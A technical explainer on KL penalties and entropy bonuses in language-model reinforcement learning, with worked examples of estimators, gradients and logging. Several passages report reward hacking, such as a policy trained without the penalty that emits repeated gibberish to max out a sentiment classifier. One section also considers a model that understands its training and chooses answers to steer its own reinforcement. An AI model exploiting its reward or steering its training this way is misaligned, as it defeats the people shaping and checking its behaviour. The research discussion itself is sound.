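# KL penalties and entropy bonuses in reinforcement learning: what they reinforce that a reward model never scores

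## The training signal and the terms added to it

KL penalties and entropy bonuses are terms that engineers add to the objective when they train a language model by reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a separate program scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty lowers the objective as the model moves away from a frozen earlier version of itself. The entropy bonus raises the objective as the model spreads its choices more widely. Both terms enter the same update as the score, but the scoring program produces neither of them.

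The best-known setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the scoring program is a reward model, a second language model fitted to human judgements. OpenAI's report on its InstructGPT models, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes a typical reward model. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI then fitted a six-billion-parameter model that gives each pair of prompt and answer a single number. The difference between two answers' numbers represents the log odds that a labeller would prefer one to the other, so a lead of one point means odds of about 2.7 to 1. Because the fit depends only on differences, the zero of the scale is arbitrary, and OpenAI shifted it so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. For tasks such as mathematics, an automatic checker often replaces the reward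 model. The reward-model score, r, is the number that either one gives a finished answer.

### One training step

The model being trained is called the policy, written π, and it is a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt. In each training step, the trainer picks a prompt and samples one or more answers from the policy. The reward model scores each answer. The trainer then subtracts a baseline from each score to get the answer's advantage. The baseline is an estimate of what an ordinary answer to that prompt would have scored.

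One simple baseline is the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. Here is an example calculation with four sampled answers.

| Answer | Score | Average of the other three | Advantage | Direct effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.67 | +1.33 | likelier |
| B | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | none |
| C | 0.5 | 1.17 | −0.67 | less likely |
| D | 0.5 | 1.17 | −0.67 | less likely |

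The parameter update that follows has the same form in all the common algorithms. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his textbook on learning from human feedback, Lambert writes it as a product of two factors. The first is the gradient of the answer's log-probability, which is the direction to move the model's parameters to make the answer more likely. The second is a number, the answer's reinforcement, that multiplies this gradient. The update makes the answer more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the number's size determines how strong the change is.

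In the table, the reinforcement is the advantage, which differs from the score: C has a positive score but loses probability. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the order of the four answers, so an agent that wanted a high score would still pick the same answer as one that wanted to be reinforced. Lambert shows that a baseline that doesn't depend on the answer has no effect on the gradient on average; it is used to make the estimate less noisy. The two agents' choices can differ only if the multiplier includes something that can change the order.

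Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used in most of the early work, adds another network to estimate how good each token (a word or piece of a word) was, so that different parts of one answer can receive different advantages. PPO also limits how far a batch of answers can move the policy, by comparing the policy with the snapshot of itself that wrote the batch. Unlike the frozen model in the KL penalty, this snapshot is updated during training, so many small permitted steps can still take the policy far from its starting point.

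### Log-probability, KL divergence and entropy

A language model writes token by token and gives each possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these, usually a tiny number, so trainers work with its natural logarithm, the log-probability, which turns the product into a sum. For an answer of three tokens:

```
probability:      0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01
log-probability:  −0.693 − 1.609 − 2.303 = −4.605
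```

The unit of a natural logarithm is the nat. Nats are convenient for comparing two models on the same answer. The log-ratio, log(π/π_ref), measures how much likelier the policy makes the answer than another model π_ref does:

```
policy 0.04, other model 0.01:  ln(0.04 / 0.01) = 1.386 nats
a log-ratio of 10 nats:         about 22,000 times likelier
```

The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over answers that the policy itself writes. Suppose that a prompt allows only two answers, A and B, that the other model gives each a probability of 0.5, and that the policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2:

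```
log-ratios:     A: ln(0.8/0.5) = +0.470    B: ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.916
KL divergence:  0.8 × 0.470 + 0.2 × (−0.916) = 0.193 nats
```

The average log-ratio, which is the KL divergence, is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. A single answer's log-ratio can be negative, as B's is. The average is weighted by the policy's own probabilities, so it grows large when the policy often writes answers that the other model would almost never write.

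Entropy needs no second model. It is the average of minus the log-probability, and it measures how spread out a distribution is:

```
0.5 and 0.5:  −0.5 ln 0.5 − 0.5 ln 0.5 = 0.693 nats
0.8 and 0.2:  −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.500 nats
```

The fall in entropy here, 0.193 nats, equals the KL divergence found above only because π_ref gave A and B equal probability. If π_ref instead gives A 0.9 and B 0.1, a policy at 0.8 and 0.2 has more entropy than π_ref (0.500 nats against 0.325), and its KL divergence from π_ref is 0.044 nats. An entropy bonus would reward the move from π_ref to that policy, while a KL penalty would penalize it. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), which compares the two kinds of term in otherwise matched training runs, draws the same distinction, that only the KL penalty refers to an external policy.

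Engineers add the entropy bonus because a policy that has settled on one way of answering stops producing alternatives it might learn from. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, describes the bonus as a common way to maintain exploration and prevent this collapse. The model's developers found that the bonus's effect depended too much on the dataset, and they preferred another method.

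### Where the reference model comes in

The frozen model in the KL penalty is the reference model, π_ref. It is usually a copy of the policy from just before reinforcement learning began.

Lambert's *Regularization*, another chapter of the textbook, gives the computation in a few lines of code. The policy generates an answer. The trainer then runs the answer through both the policy and the reference model, and each returns the probability it assigns to each token. Summing the logarithms of these probabilities gives each model's log-probability for the answer, and the difference between the two is the log-ratio. The average log-ratio over many sampled answers estimates the KL divergence. During training, the reference model only computes probabilities and generates no text.

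The trainer then charges for the log-ratio at a rate β. In the most common early form the charge comes straight off the score, which gives the adjusted reward:

```
adjusted reward = r − β × log(π / π_ref)
```

(Some trainers put the penalty into the loss as a separate term instead.)

A reward model cannot compute the second part of this formula, because its only input is text, and the penalty depends on the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to that text. On the first step of training the two models are identical, so every answer has a log-ratio of zero. Ten thousand steps later, the policy may write the same answer with a log-ratio of 15 nats. A frozen reward model returns the same score both times, but the adjusted reward has dropped by 15β.

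A KL penalty for moving away from the reference model rewards something that the reward model's score mostly doesn't contain, even though people dislike odd text and the reference model finds it unlikely. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which studied summaries of Reddit posts, tested how often a summary's log-probability under the supervised model, which was the reference model, picked out the summary that people preferred. Between two summaries from policies already trained on human feedback, it did so 50% of the time or less, no better than chance, while the reward models did so 62% of the time. Among reasonably fluent texts, then, likelihood under the reference model and human approval were close to unrelated.

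### How engineers came to add the penalty

The KL penalty comes from control theory, where "KL control" means maximising a reward minus a penalty for departing from a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied it to networks that generate sequences. They trained a small network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, kept a fixed copy as the prior policy, and then trained the network further with rewards for following rules of music theory, such as staying in key. They didn't regard the rules as a full account of good melody, and they used the fixed copy to preserve what the network had learned from real songs.

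Another network was trained on the rules alone. By the end of training, the fixed copy gave that network's notes an average log-probability of −3.65, or a probability of about 0.026 per note, which is what random choice among the 38 possible actions would give. All the networks that kept the prior in their objective stayed above this level.

Jaques and colleagues also noticed the link with entropy. If the trainer adds only log π_ref to the reward, the best policy is deterministic and always takes the single best note. The full KL term also subtracts the policy's own log-probability, which acts as an entropy bonus and keeps the choices varied. In a second experiment, on generating drug-like molecules, they found that the network could exploit the reward function by repeatedly writing the one-letter molecule "N" or by writing a long chain of carbon atoms. They dealt with this by adding penalties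 for such strings to the reward function, a remedy that works when somebody has spotted the exploit and can describe it in a rule.

A reward model learned from human choices is harder to patch in this way. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise articles and posts. They used the adjusted reward above and gave three reasons for the KL term. It acts as an entropy bonus, and it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model's scores are valid. In the style tasks it is also part of the definition of the task, because the researchers deliberately had the labellers judge only style and relied on the KL term for coherence and relevance to the passage.

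They also trained a policy without the KL penalty, on a test task whose score came from a classifier of positive and negative reviews. It produced the same string for three quite different passages: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier gave such output a mean score of about +8.0, which corresponds to 99.97% confidence that the text was positive. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus made the gibberish a little more varied but left the score just as high. These results come from one classifier and one task.

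An accident during the same project also showed the separate effects of the score and the KL term. A programming error reversed the score but left the pull towards natural language in place. Labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so the model learned overnight to write nothing else. The KL term kept the text in fluent English even though the score was reversed.

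Ziegler and colleagues had a further difficulty with β. Runs with the same β and different random seeds ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore fixed the distance and let β vary, with a controller that worked like a thermostat:

```
error  = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to ±0.2
next β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)
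```

The targets were 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 for descriptive text. If the policy is at 15 nats with a target of 10, the raw error is 0.5, the limit cuts it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. At 9 nats, β falls by 1%. At 2% a step, β takes about 35 steps to double. Under such a controller, the penalty for departing from the reference model on one answer depends on how far the policy has drifted overall. Lambert says in *Lecture 10*, part of a course that accompanies his textbook, that the original PPO paper had already offered a cruder version that doubled or halved β around a target. He says practitioners later went back to a small fixed β or, in many recipes for reasoning models, dropped the penalty altogether.

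The summarisation work of 2020 kept the penalty and measured the over-optimisation it was meant to prevent. The researchers trained policies with different values of β against an early version of their reward model and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. As the policies moved further from the reference model, the reward model's predictions kept rising while people's preferences fell, until the two were anti-correlated. With InstructGPT, the penalty became part of a recipe that many others copied. OpenAI applied it at every token, with β = 0.02, to mitigate over-optimisation of the reward model. The main version also had a third term that rewarded the policy for still predicting ordinary pretraining text. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives the rationale that was standard by then,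 that the penalty keeps the policy's answers within the range the reward model can judge and away from low-quality or gibberish text that scores highly.

### Two readings of "seeking reward"

Engineers added the KL penalty to guard against bad scores, but it also changed which answers training makes more likely. Suppose two answers have the same score, but the policy is now ten thousand times as likely as the reference model to write the first (a log-ratio of 9.2 nats) and equally likely to write the second. The first answer's adjusted reward is then lower by 0.18 points at InstructGPT's β, and by 0.92 at the β of 0.1 that Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries. An answer with a slightly better score can therefore easily end up with a lower adjusted reward than one with a slightly worse score.

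People discussing advanced AI often consider a model that understands its own training and "seeks reward". The phrase is ambiguous wherever the quantity that training reinforces differs from the one the reward model scores. It could describe a score-seeker, which chooses what it expects the reward model to score highly, or a reinforcement-seeker, which chooses what it expects training to make more likely. A score-seeker has no reason, based on the score, to care what the reference model would have written. A reinforcement-seeker might, because its closeness to the reference model partly determines what is reinforced.

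## How a KL penalty changes the reinforcement of each answer

The adjusted reward, r − β × log(π/π_ref), contains the policy's own probabilities, so it changes with every update. It therefore isn't obvious that a trainer can treat it as an ordinary score and multiply the gradient of the log-probability by it. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's InstructGPT recipe did so without a formal justification, and supplies a proof. The paper also offers a way to compare the many versions of the KL penalty in use, by the number that ends up multiplying the gradient of an answer's log-probability rather than by how the code looks.

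### The gradient of the penalised objective

The objective J is the average adjusted reward over the answers that the policy writes. Writing y for an answer and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters:

```
J  = Σ π(y) × [ r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ]

∇J = Σ ∇π(y) × [ r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ]
     − β Σ π(y) × ∇log π(y)
```

The gradient has two parts because the policy enters the objective twice. The upper line is the effect of changing how often the policy writes each answer, with the adjusted rewards held fixed. The lower line is the effect of the change in the adjusted rewards, since making an answer more likely also raises its log-ratio.

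The lower line is always zero. π(y) × ∇log π(y) equals ∇π(y), and summing ∇π(y) over all answers gives the gradient of the total probability. The total probability is 1 for any parameters, so its gradient is zero. For example, suppose an update moves 0.01 of probability from an answer at 0.7 to an answer at 0.1. The log-probability of the common answer falls by about 0.014, and that of the rare answer rises by about 0.1. Weighted by the answers' probabilities, these changes are about −0.01 and +0.01, which cancel.

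That leaves the upper line. Replacing ∇π(y) with π(y) × ∇log π(y) turns it into an average over sampled answers, which a trainer can estimate:

```
∇J = average of [ r − β log(π/π_ref) ] × ∇log π
```

Subtracting a baseline leaves this average unchanged, for the same reason that the lower line vanished. The reinforcement of a sampled answer is therefore

```
r − β × log(π/π_ref) − baseline
```

The trainer can compute the log-ratio, treat it as a fixed number and subtract it from the score. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same form, a weight times the gradient of the log-probability, for a wider family of penalties, with a different weight for each penalty.

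### Three answers, before and after drift

Suppose a prompt allows only three answers. The reference model writes A with probability 0.70, B with probability 0.25 and C with probability 0.05, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. Let the KL coefficient β be 1. On the first step the policy is identical to the reference model, so all three log-ratios are zero, and the baseline is the policy's average score, 0.70 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.35.

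| Answer | Reference probability | Score | Reinforcement on the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | −0.35 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | +0.65 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 | +1.65 |

The KL penalty contributes nothing here, and the first update is the same as it would be with no penalty at all. Now suppose that training has moved the policy to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7:

| Answer | Policy probability | Log-ratio | Adjusted reward | Reinforcement |
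|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | −1.95 | +1.95 | +1.95 |
| B | 0.2 | −0.22 | +1.22 | +1.23 |
| C | 0.7 | +2.64 | −0.64 | −0.63 |

The baseline is now the average adjusted reward, about −0.01. The reward model still gives C the highest score, but the update makes C less likely and A, the lowest-scoring answer, more likely. Without the penalty, the reinforcements at this point would be −1.6, −0.6 and +0.4, so the update would still make C more likely.

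Moving 0.01 of probability from C to A lowers the average score by 0.02, but it also lowers the KL divergence by about 0.045 nats, so the objective rises by about 0.025.

The reversal comes sooner when β is larger. When the policy gives the three answers probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, C's reinforcement is negative only if β is above about 0.39. With a β of 0.1, which Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, C's reinforcement would be +0.30. The example uses a large β because its log-ratios can't grow very large. C can be at most 20 times as likely as it was under the reference model, which is a log-ratio of about 3 nats. Real answers are hundreds of tokens long, and their log-ratios can be much larger.

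### The KL penalty as a separate loss

Many trainers leave the score unchanged and add the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term. The best-known example is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and computes the baseline from the group's scores, so it doesn't need PPO's extra network.

A trainer who wants the KL divergence in the loss has to estimate it, because the exact figure is an average over every possible answer. John Schulman, who led the work on PPO, proposed three estimators in a blog post, and they have become known as k1, k2 and k3. Each of them gives a number for one sampled answer. Here they are for the drifted policy, whose true KL divergence from the reference model is 1.61 nats:

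| Estimator | Formula | A | B | C | Average under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | log(π/π_ref) | −1.95 | −0.22 | 2.64 | 1.61 |
| k2 | ½ × (log(π/π_ref))² | 1.89 | 0.02 | 3.48 | 2.63 |
| k3 | π_ref/π − 1 + log(π/π_ref) | 4.05 | 0.03 | 1.71 | 1.61 |

k3 looks like the best of these for measuring the divergence. Its average is correct, like k1's and unlike k2's. It is also never negative, so its errors tend to be smaller than k1's when the two models are close. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) says k3 is the most commonly used because it is correct on average and never negative.

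Training uses the gradient of the estimator, though, and a good measurement can have a bad gradient. When a trainer puts an estimator in the loss, the software differentiates the number computed for each sampled answer. It takes the sample as given and ignores the fact that the same parameters also determine how often the policy writes that answer. Differentiating each formula in this way gives the number that multiplies ∇log π:

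```
k1:  1
k2:  log(π/π_ref)
k3:  1 − π_ref/π
```

The update subtracts β times this number from the answer's advantage. For k1, the number is the same for every answer and doesn't depend on the reference model. Subtracting the same constant from every advantage is equivalent to using a baseline, so k1 in the loss has no effect on average and only adds noise. In Liu and colleagues' training runs, the curves for k1 in the loss were almost indistinguishable from those with no KL penalty.

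For k2, the number is the log-ratio, as in the derivation above. When the answers come from the current policy, k2 in the loss therefore has the same average gradient as k1 in the reward, even though k2 overstates the divergence by 1 nat in the example. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) derived k2's gradient and found that it was correct before Liu and colleagues presented the equivalence as a new result.

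With k3, the penalty's gradient does depend on the reference model, but Tang and Munos show that on average it is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π) instead of the intended divergence. KL(π_ref‖π) is the average of log(π_ref/π) over answers sampled from the reference model. Tang and Munos call this the "reverse" KL, but most of the other papers use that name for KL(π‖π_ref). Both divergences are zero when the two models agree, but they lead to different final policies once a score moves the policy away from the reference model.

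Tang and Munos also show that all of k3's regularisation comes from a term added only to make the estimate less noisy. k3 is k1 plus this term, π_ref/π − 1, which averages zero. Multiplying the term by any number λ keeps the estimate correct on average but makes the pull towards the reference model λ times as strong. At λ = 0 the estimator is k1 and the pull disappears.

### The same three answers under each version

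This table gives the reinforcement of each answer when the policy gives the three answers probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. In the versions that put the KL penalty in the loss, the baseline applies only to the score.

| Answer | No penalty | k1 in the reward | k1 in the loss | k2 in the loss | k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.60 | +1.95 | −2.60 | +0.35 | +4.40 |
| B | −0.60 | +1.23 | −1.60 | −0.38 | −0.35 |
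| C | +0.40 | −0.63 | −0.60 | −2.24 | −0.53 |
| Average under the policy | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.61 | 0 |

For example, the k3 figure for A is its advantage (−1.6) minus β × (1 − 0.70/0.1), or −1.6 + 6 = 4.4.

Whenever the policy writes B, the update makes B more likely if the penalty is in the reward and less likely if k3 is in the loss, even though the score, probabilities and β are the same in both cases. Putting k2 in the loss also gives B a negative number, but only because nothing has been subtracted for the average KL penalty. All three numbers in the k2 column are 1.61 lower than with k1 in the reward, and shifting every answer's number by the same amount has no average effect. The k3 column already averages zero, so such a shift doesn't explain its negative number for B.

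An answer's probability depends on how the update changes the other answers as well as on its own reinforcement. In a toy model with one adjustable parameter per answer, B would gain a little probability on average even under k3, because C loses more. B would gain about three times as much with the penalty in the reward.

The k3 loss is also much weaker against answers that the policy has come to favour. Its number, 1 − π_ref/π, can't exceed 1, however far the policy goes:

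| How much likelier the policy makes the answer | Penalty with k1 in the reward | Penalty with k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.69β | 0.50β |
| 14 times (answer C) | 2.64β | 0.93β |
| 10,000 times | 9.21β | 0.9999β |

Under k3, an answer whose advantage is greater than β will therefore still be reinforced no matter how far the policy drifts. With k1 in the reward, the penalty grows with drift without limit. Liu and colleagues note that late in training the policy often gives its answers a higher probability than the reference model did, which is where k3 is weak.

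On the other side, k3 is much too strong. If the policy's probability of writing A fell to 0.001, a sampled A would get a push of +699 from k3 and +6.55 from k1. Only about one sample in a thousand would be an A, so the average push would be modest, but the update that contained it would be very large. Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of k3's number equals the chi-squared divergence between the two models, which can become very large when one model almost never produces what the other does. They suggest that trainers who want more stability consider a bounded alternative, such as the penalty used for the MiniMax-01 models, where the number is π − π_ref and always lies between −1 and 1.

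Putting k3 in the reward is worse. The trainer then subtracts k3's value, which is positive whether an answer's probability has risen or fallen. A's value is 4.05, so its reinforcement becomes about −4.05. The policy already writes A too rarely, and the penalty makes it even rarer, pushing the policy away from the reference model. The penalty pushes C in the right direction, but it lowers C's reinforcement by only about 0.1, to +0.30, so the update still makes C more likely.

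Shah and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, explain these failures together. The correct gradient has one part that comes from differentiating the estimator and another that comes from the change in how often the policy writes each answer. Placing the estimator in the loss keeps only the part from differentiation, while placing it in the reward keeps only the part from sampling. A trainer who does both gets the right answer with any of the unbiased estimators. For A under k3:

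```
from the loss:     1 − 7           = −6.00
from the reward:   7 − 1 − 1.95    = +4.05
sum:                                 −1.95, the log-ratio
```

k1 can go in the reward alone because the part it loses there is zero on average. Which of these versions trains better models is a separate matter, and Shah and colleagues report stable runs with k3 in the loss despite its gradient.

### Reused samples, clipping and normalisation

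The three-answer example leaves out some machinery that real trainers use, and this machinery treats the two placements differently.

Trainers often make several updates from one batch of answers, and after the first update the policy differs from the one that wrote the batch. If the older snapshot gave B a probability of 0.2 and the policy now gives it 0.3, B appears in the batch only two-thirds as often as it would under the current policy. The trainer therefore has to multiply B's contribution by 1.5, a factor called an importance weight. PPO applies this weight to the whole advantage, so a KL penalty in the reward is corrected automatically. GRPO applies it to the score's part of the update but usually not to the KL term. Liu et al. and Zhang et al. both identify this omission as a bias and offer corrected versions. Without the correction, even k2 in the loss no longer matches k1 in the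 reward.

PPO uses clipping to limit how far one batch can move the policy. Once an answer's probability has moved far enough in the favoured direction, clipping removes that answer's gradient. If the KL penalty is part of the reward, this removes the effect of both the score and the penalty. In GRPO the KL term is outside the clip, so it still pulls the policy towards the reference model after clipping has removed the score's effect.

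Normalisation can change how the answers rank by reinforcement. GRPO divides each score's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, but it doesn't divide the KL loss. In the example, the standard deviation under the drifted policy is 0.66, and the k3 reinforcements become +3.59, −0.65 and −0.33, so the update now pushes B down hardest instead of C. On a prompt where the scores are close together, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the division makes the score's part ten times larger, which has the same effect on the balance as cutting β to a tenth. Trainers who put the penalty in the reward usually subtract it before normalising, so the division rescales both parts equally and doesn't change the ranking of the answers.

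### Which tokens the penalty falls on

So far each answer has had a single number, as in the analysis by Liu and colleagues, who treat a whole answer as one action. GRPO and many other trainers compute the KL loss token by token, so tokens in the same answer can get different numbers.

An answer's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Suppose that an answer has three tokens and that the policy departs from the reference model mainly at the last one. The table shows the penalty on each token, in units of β:

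| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of the token | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Penalty in the reward | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| k2 in the loss, per token | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| k3 in the loss, per token | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.95 |

When the penalty is part of the reward, it weights each token's gradient by that token's log-ratio plus those of all later tokens. Zhang and Ba derive this in *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), as do Tang and Munos. Simple implementations multiply every token's gradient by the whole answer's total, 3.3. This gives the same gradient on average because the choice of token 3, for example, can't affect the log-ratios of tokens 1 and 2, so they act as a baseline for token 3.

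Whether the penalty is in the reward or in a per-token loss matters most when an early choice leads to later drift. For example, the policy might give each of two opening sentences, X and Y, the same probability as the reference model does. After X, its continuation is 5 nats from the reference model, while after Y it continues just as the reference model would. With the penalty in the reward, the update lowers the reinforcement of X by 5β, so the policy learns to avoid openings that lead it away from the reference model. A per-token loss pulls the continuation after X back towards the reference model, one token at a time, but does not penalize the choice of X over Y.

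For the same reason, k2 in the loss is equivalent to k1 in the reward only when the trainer squares the log-ratio of the whole answer. If the trainer instead squares each token's log-ratio and adds up the results, the gradient leaves out each token's effect on later divergence, and Tang and Munos call it a partial gradient at best. The per-token k3 loss has the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π) at each token, but the policy wrote the preceding text, whereas the divergence between whole answers in that direction would need text written by the reference model. Tang and Munos conclude that the k3 gradient isn't even a partial gradient of any existing divergence between whole answers.

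Tang and Munos regard the missing part as an implementation error. Zhang and Ba accept the derivation but still recommend the per-token loss, at least for reasoning models. They argue that reasoning traces are long and their rewards are reliable, and that in this setting penalising a token for everything that comes later doesn't help. The two pairs of researchers are partly answering different questions. Tang and Munos assume the trainer wants to limit the divergence between whole answers and ask how to do it correctly, while Zhang and Ba ask which penalty gives the better model.

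### What a "reward" curve includes

A training log usually has a curve labelled "reward", and what it includes depends on the placement. When the KL penalty is in the reward, there are two candidates, the average score and the average adjusted reward. The PPO trainer in TRL, a widely used open-source training library, records both. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, "objective/scores" is the average score from the reward model, "objective/non_score_reward" is essentially β times the summed KL, and "objective/rlhf_reward" is the score minus that amount. In the three-answer example, the curves would run as follows:

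| Logged quantity | First step | After drift |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.35 | 1.60 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 1.61 |
| Average adjusted reward | 0.35 | −0.01 |

The average score looks very good, but the adjusted reward, which the updates are supposed to increase, has fallen below its starting value. The policy has overshot, so the next updates will push C back down.

When the KL penalty is in the loss, a plot of the rewards used to compute the advantage contains only scores. The penalty is plotted separately, as in the GRPO runs of Liu and colleagues, where "Training Reward" and "KL Loss" are in different panels. A rising reward curve therefore doesn't show whether the best-scored answers are still gaining probability. In the example, the reward curve would be at 1.60 while k3 was lowering the probability of C.

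If a trainer logs the average of k3, the curve correctly estimates KL(π‖π_ref), which is 1.61 nats in the example. But the gradient of the same term acts to reduce KL(π_ref‖π), which is 1.29 nats at that point and isn't logged.

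## How an entropy bonus changes the reinforcement of each answer

An entropy bonus adds α × H to the objective, where H is the policy's entropy. Its effect on a single answer follows from the same derivation as for the KL penalty:

```
H  = −Σ π(y) × log π(y)

∇H = −Σ ∇π(y) × log π(y)  −  Σ π(y) × ∇log π(y)
```

The last sum is zero, as before, and the other becomes an average over sampled answers, each with the multiplier −log π. The average of −log π is the entropy itself, so H is the natural baseline:

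```
bonus's contribution to an answer's reinforcement = α × (−log π − H)
```

Here is the contribution for the drifted policy in the three-answer example, which has an entropy of 0.80 nats, with α = 1 and no KL penalty:

| Answer | Policy probability | −log π | From the bonus | From the score | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 2.30 | +1.50 | −1.60 | −0.10 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.61 | +0.81 | −0.60 | +0.21 |
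| C | 0.7 | 0.36 | −0.45 | +0.40 | −0.05 |

Only C has positive reinforcement without the entropy bonus, but only B does once it is added. The bonus raises the reinforcement of any answer whose probability is below about 0.45 (e to the power −0.80) and lowers it for any answer above that.

The bonus depends only on how often the policy writes an answer, so it favours rare answers whether or not they are good. On the first step, when the policy still equals the reference model, it contributes −0.39 to A, +0.64 to B and +2.25 to C. This happens to help, because the rarest answer, C, also has the best score. If the scores of A and C were swapped, C would get −1.65 from its score and +2.25 from the bonus, so it would be the worst answer and the only one with a positive reinforcement. In a language model, nearly all the answers the policy rarely writes are bad.

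### The entropy bonus inside a KL penalty

Splitting the logarithm in the KL divergence gives an identity:

```
KL(π‖π_ref) = average of log π − average of log π_ref
            = −H − average of log π_ref
```

For the drifted policy, the KL divergence is −0.80 + 2.41 = 1.61 nats, as before. Subtracting β times the KL divergence is therefore the same as adding β × H and adding β × log π_ref to each answer's score. A KL penalty already contains an entropy bonus of weight β, plus a term that favors answers to which the reference model assigns high probability. Using a separate entropy bonus of weight α as well gives a total entropy weight of α + β.

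The KL penalty's contribution to each answer's reinforcement splits in the same way. With β = 1 and the averages subtracted:

| Answer | Entropy part, drifted policy | Reference part, drifted policy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.50 | +2.05 | +3.55 |
| B | +0.81 | +1.02 | +1.83 |
| C | −0.45 | −0.59 | −1.03 |

Here the two parts of the KL penalty push in the same direction, because the policy has shifted toward the answer that is least likely under the reference model. On the first step they cancel exactly. C gets +2.25 for being rare under the policy and −2.25 for being rare under the reference model, so the KL penalty has no effect on that step, while a plain entropy bonus does.

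If the reference model gives every answer the same probability, the KL penalty's reward for likely answers is the same for all of them and doesn't affect the gradient. With N possible answers, the KL divergence is then log N − H, where H is the policy's entropy, so penalising it has the same gradient as an entropy bonus. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) uses a uniform reference policy to reproduce the standard bonus "up to a constant". The constant can matter when a task takes a variable number of steps.

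### Entropy now and entropy later

Most entropy bonuses in policy-gradient training reward only how widely the policy spreads probability over its current options. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which introduced the A3C algorithm, adds the gradient of the entropy at the current step to the ordinary update and leaves the returns (the summed later rewards) unchanged. The original PPO paper, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), also adds an entropy term to its objective. The practice continues in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains an agent for an online strategy game with a PPO loss and a plain entropy bonus. The agent's developers tried replacing the bonus with a pull towards several hand-written strategies, but saw no improvement.

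Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds the entropy at every later step to the return, so an action gets credit for the choices it leaves open. Schulman and colleagues compare the KL term to a penalty for "mental effort" and point out that the one-step version counts an action's immediate effect on this penalty but ignores its delayed effects.

Suppose an agent can enter a corridor with one exit, worth 1 point, or a hall with eight doors, all worth 0. If it picks among the eight doors with equal probability, its entropy in the hall is log 8, or 2.08 nats. When entropy is included in the return with a coefficient of α = 1, the hall is worth 2.08 and the corridor 1, so the update favours the hall. With a one-step bonus, the hall is still worth 0. That bonus makes the agent's first choice less predictable but gives no credit for reaching a place with many doors. In *Reinforcement Learning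 with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) call this distinction crucial because only the method that includes entropy in the return maximises the entropy of the agent's whole trajectory.

For a language model, the steps are tokens. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) derives the gradient of the entropy of a whole sequence, in which each token's multiplier includes the log-probabilities of the tokens after it. For the three-token answer used earlier to illustrate log-probability, the multipliers before subtracting any baseline are:

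| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Bonus on the current choice only | 0.69 | 1.61 | 2.30 |
| Later entropy included | 4.61 | 3.91 | 2.30 |

*SCOPE-RL* (2025) makes the same split between a part that changes the spread of the current choice and a part that changes which later situations the model reaches. Its theoretical analysis covers only the first part.

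A KL penalty contains an entropy bonus, and where the penalty is applied determines which tokens' entropy the bonus covers. When the penalty is part of the reward, an early token is also penalized for the log-ratios of later tokens, so the bonus includes their entropy too. When the penalty is computed token by token in the loss using the k2 estimator (half the squared log-ratio), the bonus covers only the current token's entropy.

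Schulman and colleagues compared the two kinds of bonus on Atari games. They took an algorithm already tuned for the one-step bonus, included the entropy in the returns without retuning, and trained for 320 million frames. The new version did as well as the original, or possibly better. With three random seeds per game, the comparison shows little more than that the change did no obvious harm.

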